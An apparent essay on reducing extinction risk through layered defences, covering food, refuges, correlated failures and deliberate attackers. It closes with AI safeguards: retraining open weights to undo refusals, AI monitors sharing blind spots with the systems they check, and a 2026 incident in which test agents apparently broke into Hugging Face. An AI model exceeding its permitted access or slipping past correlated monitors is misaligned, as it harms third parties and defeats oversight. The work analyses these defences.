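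*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a worse disaster, one that prevents all outdoor planting in the United States. It finds that the most promising replacement is to feed natural gas to bacteria in large tanks and dry them into a protein-rich powder. Companies already do this on a small scale, mostly for animal feed. The paper suggests that, with some warning, American industry could feed the country this way, though people would need other foods or supplements for complete nutrition. The plan depends on working gas fields, power stations and factories, and a nuclear war would probably hit some of those.

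*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that balanced diets of resilient foods are feasible, but lists industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. The outlook for trade is poor. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled trade between countries as a network and found that a worldwide loss of infrastructure could cut food imports by 25 to 50 per cent. They think a loss of sunlight would probably be more disruptive. Exporters such as Russia and the United States would then have the worst harvests, and would want to keep what they grew. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), even a limited war disrupts food prices, water, power and finance at the same time, overwhelming governments just when people most need them.

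Avoiding famine among eight billion people takes ships, factories and cooperation. These are much less important for avoiding extinction, because a few thousand people may be able to live off a forest. According to Penn State's *How would nuclear winter impact food production*, people in wet tropical forests could still gather cassava, wild mushrooms, palms and edible insects during a nuclear winter, although rainfall there might drop by 90 per cent for several years.

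### Are purpose-built refuges worth having?

A refuge is a place, built or natural, where a group could survive a global catastrophe and later help rebuild. Jebari's underground refuges would be self-sufficient and always occupied. A shelter that people enter only after a warning is useless if they are already infected by then, or if no warning comes.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that such refuges would add little. Some catastrophes would kill the people in the refuge too, and many others would leave plenty of survivors outside, with more skills and supplies than any refuge could hold. A refuge would make a difference only if a catastrophe killed everyone except its residents. The world already has people who might survive in such a case, including submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of government and private shelters.

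An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that one global catastrophe in 100 would kill everyone now alive, including all the isolated groups, and that whatever killed them would also kill the residents of a new refuge four times in five. The refuge would then save humanity in one global catastrophe in 500:

1/100 × 1/5 = 1/500

A refuge whose residents survived a fifth of the catastrophes that killed everyone else would lower the chance of extinction after a global catastrophe, e in the three-layer model, from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. That small absolute reduction is a fifth of the remaining risk. If the residents survived only one in a hundred of those catastrophes, the refuge would remove only a hundredth of the risk. So the value of a refuge depends on how different it is from the places where people are already isolated.

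Existing groups have weaknesses that a purpose-built refuge could avoid. A missile submarine carries about 150 people, mostly men, and must return to port for food after a few months. Uncontacted peoples know how to live without industry, but they have no immunity to many common diseases. Government bunkers usually hold few people in peacetime, and an enemy may target them. Beckstead's argument is therefore strong for a nuclear winter, in which food matters more than shelter, but weaker for a disease that spreads unnoticed for a year.

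Few people would stay underground for life, so the staff of Jebari's refuges would have to change, and each new arrival could bring the disease in. New residents would need to spend longer in quarantine than the longest possible incubation period, which nobody knows for an unknown disease. Self-sufficiency is also hard to achieve. In 1991 eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona. They went hungry for much of it, and the managers had to pump in oxygen after the level fell dangerously low.

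Later proposals try to avoid the cost of building refuges from scratch. In 2017, Alexey Turchin and Brian Green suggested that navies could convert old nuclear submarines into refuges, since these already make their own air and water. In 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs grants for biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, argued for large numbers of cheap shelters in ordinary buildings instead of a few elaborate bunkers. Fans would push filtered air into a room so that germs cannot leak in. Such rooms could protect far more people from an airborne disease than bunkers could. Their occupants would still need food from outside, which would leave them vulnerable if mirror-image bacteria were killing crops.

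### Islands as refuges

An island country that shuts out a disease could act as a refuge, because it keeps its farms, hospitals and universities, and millions of people who know how to run a modern society. In a paper published online in 2019, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, public health researchers in New Zealand, scored 20 island countries on features that would help in an extreme pandemic, such as distance from other countries, food and energy supplies, and political stability. Australia came first, then New Zealand and Iceland. A later study of nuclear winter compared 38 island countries on 13 features. Australia and New Zealand again did best, and Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu also did well.

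The COVID-19 pandemic gave the first ranking some support, because Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and had few deaths before most people were vaccinated. But both countries kept importing goods throughout. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and farms produce much less food without diesel. Australia might also be a target in a nuclear war because it hosts US military bases. Xia's team expected refugees from hungry countries to try to reach both places.

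New Zealand could in principle feed itself without trade, but it has not prepared to do so. Wilson and colleagues, in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), calculated that a combination of wheat and carrots would feed the whole population from the least land. With 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, crop yields would fall by 61 per cent, and the country's present production of frost-resistant crops would be 71 per cent short of what its people needed. The calculation left out stocks of milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, which would help for a while. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* (2025) finds that gardens and parks in one New Zealand city, Palmerston North, could feed about a fifth of its people in a normal climate, and that the rest would depend on farmland just outside the city.

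A high rank means only that a country starts with advantages. To become a refuge, it would also need seed, fuel, spare parts and a rationing plan, most of which are cheap compared with a bunker for a few hundred people.

### How many survivors would be enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals that has a good chance, such as 95 per cent, of lasting for a stated period. For humans, the number depends on the period, the place and how much risk one accepts.

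Very small groups can die out through bad luck. A harsh winter may kill all the young men in a group of 20, or its next ten children may all be boys. Inbreeding is a slower danger. A group with N people who have children passes on a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of its genetic variety to each new generation, so after t generations it keeps:

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

A population with 50 breeding adults would keep about 90 per cent of its genetic diversity after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, and one with 500 would keep about 99 per cent. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed 50 as the minimum for avoiding serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 for staying able to adapt. Conservationists still use these numbers as rules of thumb. The total population has to be a few times larger, since it also includes children, old people and adults who never become parents.

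A population can last for generations after starting with very few people. Most of the present population of Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, descends from about 15 people who settled there in the nineteenth century. Some 200 years after the first of them arrived, about 230 people live on the island, with unusually high rates of asthma. However, ships brought the islanders supplies, so they were never wholly on their own.

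A few hundred to a few thousand people living together could therefore probably survive if they had food. How survivors are spread matters as much as how many there are. Eight thousand people in one valley would be safe from inbreeding, while the same number in 200 groups of 40, each unaware of the others, might die out one group at a time.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who has worked on global catastrophes, tried in 2020 to judge whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She took three cases:

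- Half the world's people die, but buildings and the climate are undamaged. She thought extinction "exceedingly unlikely".
- Ninety per cent die, with heavy damage to infrastructure and a severe change in the climate. She thought it "very unlikely".
- In the worst case 99.99 per cent die, again with heavy damage and a changed climate, leaving about 800,000 people. She thought it "fairly unlikely".

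Her reasoning for the first case is typical. Survivors would live at first on what was in shops and warehouses. They would fight over these supplies, but the supplies would keep a smaller number of people alive for between one and ten years, during which they could learn to farm, hunt and fish. She expected tens of millions to do so. These are one person's careful guesses, since no comparable event has happened. They also cover only the first generation, so they are little help in judging whether a society might never recover and die out centuries later.

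There is reason to think survivors could return to farming, because people in several parts of the world began to farm independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops and animals, which took the first farmers many generations to breed. It is less clear whether they would industrialise again. The Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and other countries copied it. We cannot tell from one case whether industry tends to follow from farming or needed rare luck.

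Survivors could also lose knowledge. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Aboriginal Tasmanians gave up bone tools and other complex skills after the rising sea cut them off from Australia, because a small population has fewer experts to learn from. Other anthropologists reply that the Tasmanians may have stopped making things they no longer needed. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would have libraries, but books leave out much of what a skilled worker knows. A group of 800,000 could preserve blacksmithing or midwifery far more easily than computer chip-making, which takes thousands of specialised suppliers.

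Survivors would also find fuel harder to reach. The first industrial societies burned coal from near the surface, but miners have since taken much of the most accessible coal and oil. The science writer Lewis Dartnell argues that a society could industrialise again without these deposits, but more slowly. It could make iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian companies still do, and draw power from rivers and wind. It would also find huge amounts of refined steel, copper and aluminium in abandoned cities. A shortage of coal would probably still delay recovery, and a long delay would leave more time for other disasters to happen.

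A society that recovers from a catastrophe may not be a good one. After the Black Death, labourers in much of western Europe used the shortage of workers to win higher wages and more freedom, while in the east landowners later tied peasants more firmly to the land. After a global catastrophe, whoever controlled the food or weapons might end up in charge. Planners can do little about how survivors will treat one another, but they can avoid choosing a refuge's residents by wealth or military rank.

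### Settlements beyond Earth

No refuge on Earth protects against something that reaches the whole planet, such as a lethal poison throughout the atmosphere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that settling other planets may one day protect people against these threats. A town on Mars would be out of reach of anything that spreads through the Earth's air or water. But a gamma-ray burst strong enough to endanger the Earth would also hit Mars, although people already living underground there would be better protected. A hostile agent able to build spacecraft could also follow the settlers to Mars.

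Such a settlement would protect humanity only if it could last without help from Earth, and that is decades away at best. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they have always depended on supplies from Earth. A town on Mars would have to make its own air, food, medicines, pumps and spacesuits, and replace the machines that make them. It would need at least the hundreds or thousands of people that a group of survivors on Earth would need, and probably many more because its technology would be so complex.

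For most threats, a refuge on Earth would be better and cheaper than one in space. Even after a large asteroid impact, the Earth would have breathable air, normal gravity and plenty of water. Antarctica is far easier to live in than Mars. The argument for settling space is strongest over the very long term, when even rare disasters that affect a whole planet become likely.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make extinction more likely. Long-range missiles, a space technology, have already made nuclear war faster and harder to control. He also fears that states would use asteroids as weapons. Settlements on other worlds would in time become separate states, perhaps with people whose bodies and values had changed, and they might fight the Earth with weapons that could wreck a planet. Governments might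 use such threats to justify more control over their citizens than any modern democracy would accept. Deudney would limit human activity in space to uses that help protect the Earth, and would put off colonisation for a long time.

Deudney's critics answer that an asteroid is a poor weapon, since it may take years to arrive and the target can see it coming. They add that several independent worlds would be hard to destroy together, even if they were hostile. The second reply holds only once the settlements can survive alone. Before then, a war between them and the Earth could destroy both, so the new dangers Deudney describes may well come before the protection does.

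## Why safeguards fail together

Prevention, response and resilience can all look strong in an ordinary year but weaken together in a crisis. A country at war may neglect safety in its laboratories, hide an outbreak from its enemies and use up the grain that would have fed survivors. The risk of extinction depends on how strong the later layers are once the earlier ones have failed.

### When multiplying is valid

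The formula p = c × g × e allows for shared weaknesses, because g and e are conditional on the failure of the earlier layers. Multiplying each layer's average failure rate instead gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently.

People confuse the two because they look the same on paper, and because an analyst with little evidence for g or e may use the layer's record in ordinary emergencies instead.

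That substitution can produce a large error. Suppose that in 90 per cent of possible worlds institutions are sound, and each of three layers fails 1 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent institutions are rotten, and each layer fails half the time. Within either kind of world, the layers fail independently. Nobody knows which kind of world they live in, so each layer's average failure rate is:

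0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

Multiplying the averages suggests that all three layers fail together about once in 5,000 threats:

0.059 × 0.059 × 0.059 = 0.0002

The true chance comes from working out each kind of world separately:

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125

That is 1.25 per cent, about 60 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the rotten worlds, where all three layers fail together one time in eight.

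Conditional probabilities give the same answer. If the first layer fails, there is an 85 per cent chance that the world is rotten, which raises the second layer's chance of failing from 5.9 per cent to about 43 per cent. If the second layer fails too, the world is almost certainly rotten, and the third has about a 50 per cent chance of failing. Multiplying 5.9, 43 and 50 per cent gives roughly 1.25 per cent.

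In this example, the layers' failures are correlated only because every layer depends on the quality of the same institutions, not because one layer damages another. Making every layer perfect in worlds with sound institutions would remove less than a ten-thousandth of the risk, while halving the chance that institutions are rotten would halve the risk. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would also roughly halve the risk, although multiplying the average failure rates would suggest a 17-fold cut.

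### The beta-factor model

Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. Let q be the chance that a safeguard fails when someone needs it, and let β be the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other safeguard. Two similar safeguards then fail together with a probability of about:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If q is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the result is:

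0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

If the two safeguards failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.01², or 0.0001. The shared cause makes it about 11 times as high. A third similar safeguard would make hardly any difference if the shared cause disabled it too. The chance of all three failing would still be about 0.001, compared with one in a million if they failed independently.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier study of hardware that had some data for β values between 0.07 and 0.4, so a β of 0.1 is not pessimistic. It also repeats that study's example of a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if the components were independent, but only about five times with a realistic allowance for common causes.

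Littlewood doubts that β stays the same as components improve. In the example above, engineers might find and remove every fault that affects only one safeguard and miss the shared ones. Then each safeguard's chance of failure, q, would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, but the chance that both failed would still be about 0.001.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a German project in which three teams each wrote a program to shut down a reactor. All three worked from the same specification, the document that sets out what the program must do. Of the 104 known faults, 12 came from the specification. After testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the teams' own mistakes but few of the faults in their shared instructions.

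### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s some computer scientists promoted N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on the result. Supporters expected this to be very reliable because they assumed the versions would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment.

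Knight and Leveson then gave all the programs the same million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to a calculation from their individual failure rates in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

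Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

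In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from Knight and Leveson's data that a vote among three programs still failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 600 times less often than a single program.

### The critics and the reply

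Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students criticised the experiment. They said that Knight and Leveson had used students working without proper methods, had tested the programs too little and had chosen too small a task. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

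After almost five years of such criticism, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier studies, which had also used students. The 200 cases were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own work. For the six programs, the critics had counted identical faults but had not measured how often programs failed on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. The critics' specification had also prescribed many details of the solution, which left the programmers less room to differ.

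Knight and Leveson also cited a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which again did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in that experiment. This makes it hard to blame the result on careless work at two universities.

The size of the effect is less certain. Bishop points out that the missile program combines many yes-or-no conditions, so one condition can hide an error in another. When the other conditions stop hiding the errors, several programs may fail at once. He thinks the task may be close to a worst case for this effect. Knight and Leveson had already warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Excess joint failures have appeared in several experiments, but there is no reason to expect them to occur at ten times the independent rate elsewhere.

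Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 AI models to produce 48 usable programs in three programming languages. On a million inputs they found 429 joint failures, where 115 would have been expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs drew the wrong circle around three points, and this mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' systems. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, but voting helped little when two of the three programs shared the mistake.

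### Why diversity can do better than independence

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate programmers might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to defeat anyone. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the chance that two such programs both fail is:

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It cannot be negative, so programs written by the same method fail independently at best, and only if every input is equally hard. The formula also applies to the sound and rotten worlds. With two layers, the square of the average is 0.0035 and the variance is 0.0216, so the chance that both layers fail is 2.5 per cent.

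Hardware behaves the same way, as Littlewood illustrates with two emergency cooling pumps. Suppose one situation in ten is severe enough to disable every pump of this type, and the pumps never fail otherwise. The pair then fails as often as a single pump, one time in ten, so the second pump adds no protection.

Two safeguards of different kinds need not find the same situations hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), by Littlewood and Douglas Miller, showed that safeguards produced by deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose that half of all emergencies are floods and half are fires. Safeguard A fails in 19 per cent of floods and 1 per cent of fires, and safeguard B does the reverse. Each fails in 10 per cent of emergencies overall, so independence predicts that both fail in 1 per cent.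 But in a flood or a fire alike, the chance that both fail is:

0.19 × 0.01 = 0.0019

The two safeguards fail together about five times less often than independence predicts, because each is strong where the other is weak.

Bishop describes a European project in which separate teams each wrote a program to protect a reactor. For some pairs of faults, one program could err only by answering "1" instead of "0", and the other only by answering "0" instead of "1", so the two could never be wrong together. Other pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, so using different teams does not guarantee that joint failures will be rare.

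Diversity can also help keep survivors alive. An Antarctic station is well placed to escape a pandemic but grows almost no food, while a well-connected farming region can feed itself but the disease would reach it early. Protecting both might be better than protecting two Antarctic stations, even if each station were safer than the farming region on average.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake off Japan disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down as designed, and emergency diesel generators started to power the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, whose defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres.

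The plant had 13 emergency generators, but after the wave only one could still supply power. The water had flooded generators in basements, pumps on the shore that cooled them, and switchboards that distributed their electricity. Three reactors lost their cooling and their cores melted. If each generator had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing even six at once would be about two in a billion. An engineer could not have judged the real danger from that calculation, because a single wave could disable nearly all the generators.

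The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building on higher ground. It kept two other reactors at the plant safe. Two more air-cooled generators escaped the flood, but water flooded the switchboards they depended on. Despite their different cooling system, they shared the seawater-cooled generators' vulnerability to flooding.

The same disaster weakened the emergency response outside the plant. The earthquake damaged roads and telephone links. Officials were supposed to direct the response from a centre about 5 kilometres away. It lost power at first and had no filters to keep out radioactive material, and they abandoned it within days. One event had affected all five levels of defence in depth at the nuclear plant, from normal operation to the protection of the public. The last level still helped, because most people near the plant left before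 receiving a large dose of radiation.

The institutional safeguards also had a common cause of failure, because the plant's owner and the regulator both wanted the plant to keep running and so were poor checks on each other. In 2008 the owner calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it did not strengthen the defences in time. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, did not make it do so.

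### War, poor governance and dependence on trade

A risk factor weakens the defences without itself causing extinction, and it can affect several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which can hinder the cooperation that many safeguards depend on, even if it never becomes a global catastrophe.

War between major powers could weaken all three layers. Governments might rush new weapons into use and stop sharing information about dangerous research. If a disease broke out, they might conceal it. In 1918, censors in several warring countries kept bad news about influenza out of the newspapers while armies crowded soldiers into camps and ships. War also destroys ports, farms and food stores that survivors would need.

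These effects multiply. If war doubled each of c, g and e, the chance of extinction would be eight times as high:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If one year in ten is a war year of this kind, 47 per cent of the total risk falls in those years, and preventing the wars would remove about 41 per cent of the total. The doubling is invented, since nobody has measured how war affects the three factors, but the calculation illustrates how avoiding war could reduce the risk from threats unrelated to weapons.

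Poor governance can also weaken several safeguards at once. A state that cannot inspect its laboratories will probably also struggle to trace infected people or ration food. It is harder to notice poor governance than a war, because governance can get worse slowly and without any dramatic event.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that growing specialisation and dependence on other countries may weaken resilience. A country that imports its fuel, fertiliser and medicines can lose all of them if trade stops. But trade also lets a region with a good harvest feed one whose crops have failed, and shared institutions help countries coordinate. Interdependence is therefore useful when a disaster strikes only some places, but most dangerous when it strikes suppliers everywhere at once.

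Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2015) described "synchronous failure", in which several stresses build up slowly and at the same time until a system becomes vulnerable to a cascade. The system might withstand any one of these stresses but fail under all of them together, so an analyst who studied each separately could miss the danger.

### One catastrophe after another

A global catastrophe leaves humanity weaker for the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. For example, a nuclear winter might leave survivors in a few farming regions, and a pandemic might then reach those regions before people elsewhere had recovered.

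"Defence in depth against human extinction" compares safeguards failing together to the deadliest accident in aviation history. On 27 March 1977, a bomb exploded at an airport on Gran Canaria. It killed nobody, but airliners had to land on nearby Tenerife instead. The parked aircraft there blocked the route that planes normally took to the start of the runway. This removed a safeguard, because departing planes had to use the runway itself to get there. In thick fog, one jumbo jet began to take off while another was still on the runway, and the collision killed 583 people.

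The danger from a second catastrophe depends partly on how long recovery takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unrelated global catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year. If recovery from the first takes 20 years, the chance that a second starts during that time is:

1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

If recovery takes five years, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Faster recovery therefore reduces the risk of extinction even if everyone who survived the first catastrophe would also have lived through a slower recovery.

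It may be too optimistic to assume that the second catastrophe is unrelated to the first. Hunger can lead to war, refugees can spread disease, and damaged laboratories can release dangerous germs. Other links reduce the danger. For example, a collapse of air travel would slow a new epidemic. Historical disasters give examples of both kinds of link, but none was severe enough to show how survivors of a global catastrophe would cope with another.

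### The multiple-stage fallacy

Failing to think conditionally can make almost anything seem unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about AI, calls one version of this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability without assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies them to get a very low figure.

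A well-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president. Giving Trump a 50 per cent chance at each produced an overall chance of about 2 per cent:

0.5^6 = 0.016

Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky gives three reasons why such estimates tend to be too low:

- People do not fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived five obstacles is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent.
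- People are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 per cent. If ten stages each have a true probability of 95 per cent, the product is 60 per cent. Giving each 85 per cent cuts it to 20 per cent.
- People overlook other routes to the same result that skip some of the stages.

Defenders of the method reply that an event that truly requires many things to happen is less likely than any one of them, and that people often forget this. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its event was only a special case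 of the first. Writing out the stages protects people from being persuaded by a vivid story. Trump's victory also does not by itself prove that Silver's figure was wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen.

Both sides can be right, because multiplying the stages is valid and the mistake lies in how people estimate them. The complaint about overlooked routes has little force against the three-layer model for a single threat, because every route to extinction has to involve a catastrophe that becomes global and then leaves no lasting survivors. A threat that is global from the start has a g close to 1. The complaint about conditioning applies fully. In the example of the sound and rotten worlds, an analyst who used 5.9 per cent for every layer would be failing to condition the later estimates on the earlier failures.

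Before choosing a value for e, an analyst can describe a world in which prevention and response have already failed, consider what probably went wrong, and then judge how well food stores and refuges would work there. As a further check, a second analyst can estimate the whole probability of extinction directly. If the two answers differ by a factor of 100, at least one analyst has missed something.

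### Separation, diversity and independent institutions

Physical separation is the simplest protection against a common cause, but it has to cover everything a safeguard needs. Two of Fukushima's generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchboards were in a flooded basement. Separation can also expose equipment to a different danger. A generator on an upper floor is safer from water, but an earthquake will usually shake it harder.

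Different safeguards also need different people to maintain them. In May 1983 an airliner flying from Miami to the Bahamas lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left the rubber seals off the same part in each engine. The crew shut down one engine, lost the other two, and landed after restarting the first. Assigning different mechanics to different engines makes such a repeated mistake less likely, but it requires more trained staff on duty.

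Diversity protects against faults that separation cannot, such as a flaw in a design that everyone has copied. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has one protection system that runs on software and a second that does not. The software system was meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the British regulator accepted a figure of one in 1,000, after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. A cautious figure leaves some margin in case the systems' failures are linked in a way that nobody has found.

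Writing three different programs costs roughly three times as much as writing one, and someone has to maintain all three. The benefit is also hard to measure. In their earlier paper, Littlewood and colleagues compared two sets of experimental data. In Knight and Leveson's data, voting tended to bring a larger gain when the programs were better, but in NASA's data it tended to bring a smaller one. They concluded that nobody can count on several programs being better value than one good one.

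Using different kinds of safeguards against extinction has drawbacks and may not stop them from failing together. Growing several staple crops lowers yields somewhat in good years, and three vaccine technologies need three sets of factories and specialists. Proposed methods of controlling advanced AI may also share failure modes, so combining several may give less protection than their individual strengths suggest. Diversity is most valuable when it is chosen to guard against a specific common cause of failure, such as a plant disease that could destroy one crop but not another.

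Independent institutions can catch mistakes that a single organisation would repeat. In 2012 Japan set up a new nuclear regulator outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its stricter reviews kept most of the country's reactors closed for years, and Japan had to import more gas and coal. Independence also slows decisions, which could be harmful in an outbreak where cases double every five days.

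Two legally independent agencies can make the same mistake because they employ people from the same universities, consult the same experts and read the same data. The three centres that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 calculated its orbit separately, but they used the same telescope observations. Their agreement was good evidence against a mistake in the calculations, but much weaker evidence against a fault in the observations. When comparing two institutions, it is useful to ask which errors would mislead both and whether anyone else could notice them. Adding more institutions without asking this can be wasteful or even harmful. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy can itself cause accidents.

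## Deliberate attackers and advanced AI

An attacker can study a defence, choose the weakest route through it and try again after failing. A saboteur, for example, would look for the one switchboard that every generator needs, whereas a tsunami floods whatever lies low enough. Safeguards have mostly been tested by accidents and natural events, so their records overstate how well they protect against a deliberate attacker.

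### Nine routes out of ten

Suppose that there are ten routes through a layer and that the layer blocks nine. A random hazard, equally likely to take any route, gets through one time in ten. So does an attacker who has one try and no idea which route is open. An attacker who knows the open route gets through every time. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the attacker knows, the pass-through probability is:

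0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Improving the layer may not stop a deliberate attacker. If it blocked five of ten routes, blocking four more would cut a random hazard's chance of getting through from one in two to one in ten, but an attacker who knew the last open route would still get through.

A random hazard would pass three such layers one time in 1,000, while an attacker who knew all three open routes would always pass. An attacker who has to search may need up to 1,000 tries if they learn only whether the whole attempt worked, but at most 30 if they can test one layer at a time. A poorly made combination lock has this weakness when each wheel clicks at the right number.

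Detection makes searching dangerous. Suppose each blocked try carries a 20 per cent chance that the defenders catch the attacker for good. The open route is equally likely to be the attacker's first choice, second choice and so on up to the tenth, and the attacker has to escape capture after every wrong choice. The chance of getting through one layer is then:

(1 − 0.8^10) / (10 × 0.2) = 0.45

For three layers it is about 9 per cent, which is 90 times the figure for a random hazard but far better than no protection. A layer that raises an alarm when it blocks someone is much more useful against an attacker than one that blocks silently.

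Vaccines against nine of the ten most likely kinds of virus might stop most natural outbreaks, but a well-informed group planning an attack would pick the tenth and order DNA from a company that does not screen orders. Filtered air and good masks work against almost any airborne germ, so they leave attackers fewer alternatives.

Real attackers are often badly informed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists. It had earlier tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Expert advice could have corrected its mistakes, and one concern about AI is that it could provide such advice. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new AI models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

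### Layered safeguards in AI development

AI developers may have to defend against both people who want to misuse a system and a system that works against its own safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, recommends defence in depth and illustrates it with a Swiss cheese diagram. A developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. Controls outside the company, such as checks on laboratory materials, would still apply if all of these failed.

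An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers had already begun to combine safeguards across training, release and later monitoring. Twelve companies published or revised safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. But the frameworks are largely voluntary, and outsiders have checked compliance only to a limited extent.

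The evidence on how well the safeguards work is mixed. For one common kind of attack, developers report how often attackers succeed within ten tries, which is a fairer test than a single try because real attackers can also try again. According to the 2026 report, this rate has been falling but is still relatively high.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can remove several layers of defence at once. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and retrain it to undo its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

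Developers also use AI systems to check other AI systems, but these checks may be less independent than developers expect. In a study described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites research in which models' errors became more alike as they became more capable, and in which models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. If that trend continues, an AI monitor will be most likely to miss the same problems as the system it checks when that system is most dangerous.

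Two developers' documents from 2026 show how much the layers depend on company decisions. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks under its own framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber-attack requests, and OpenAI restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. According to the news site Semafor, the company dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. If companies can withdraw safeguards under pressure from rivals, those safeguards may be missing when competition is most intense.

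### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, handled computer security problems. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

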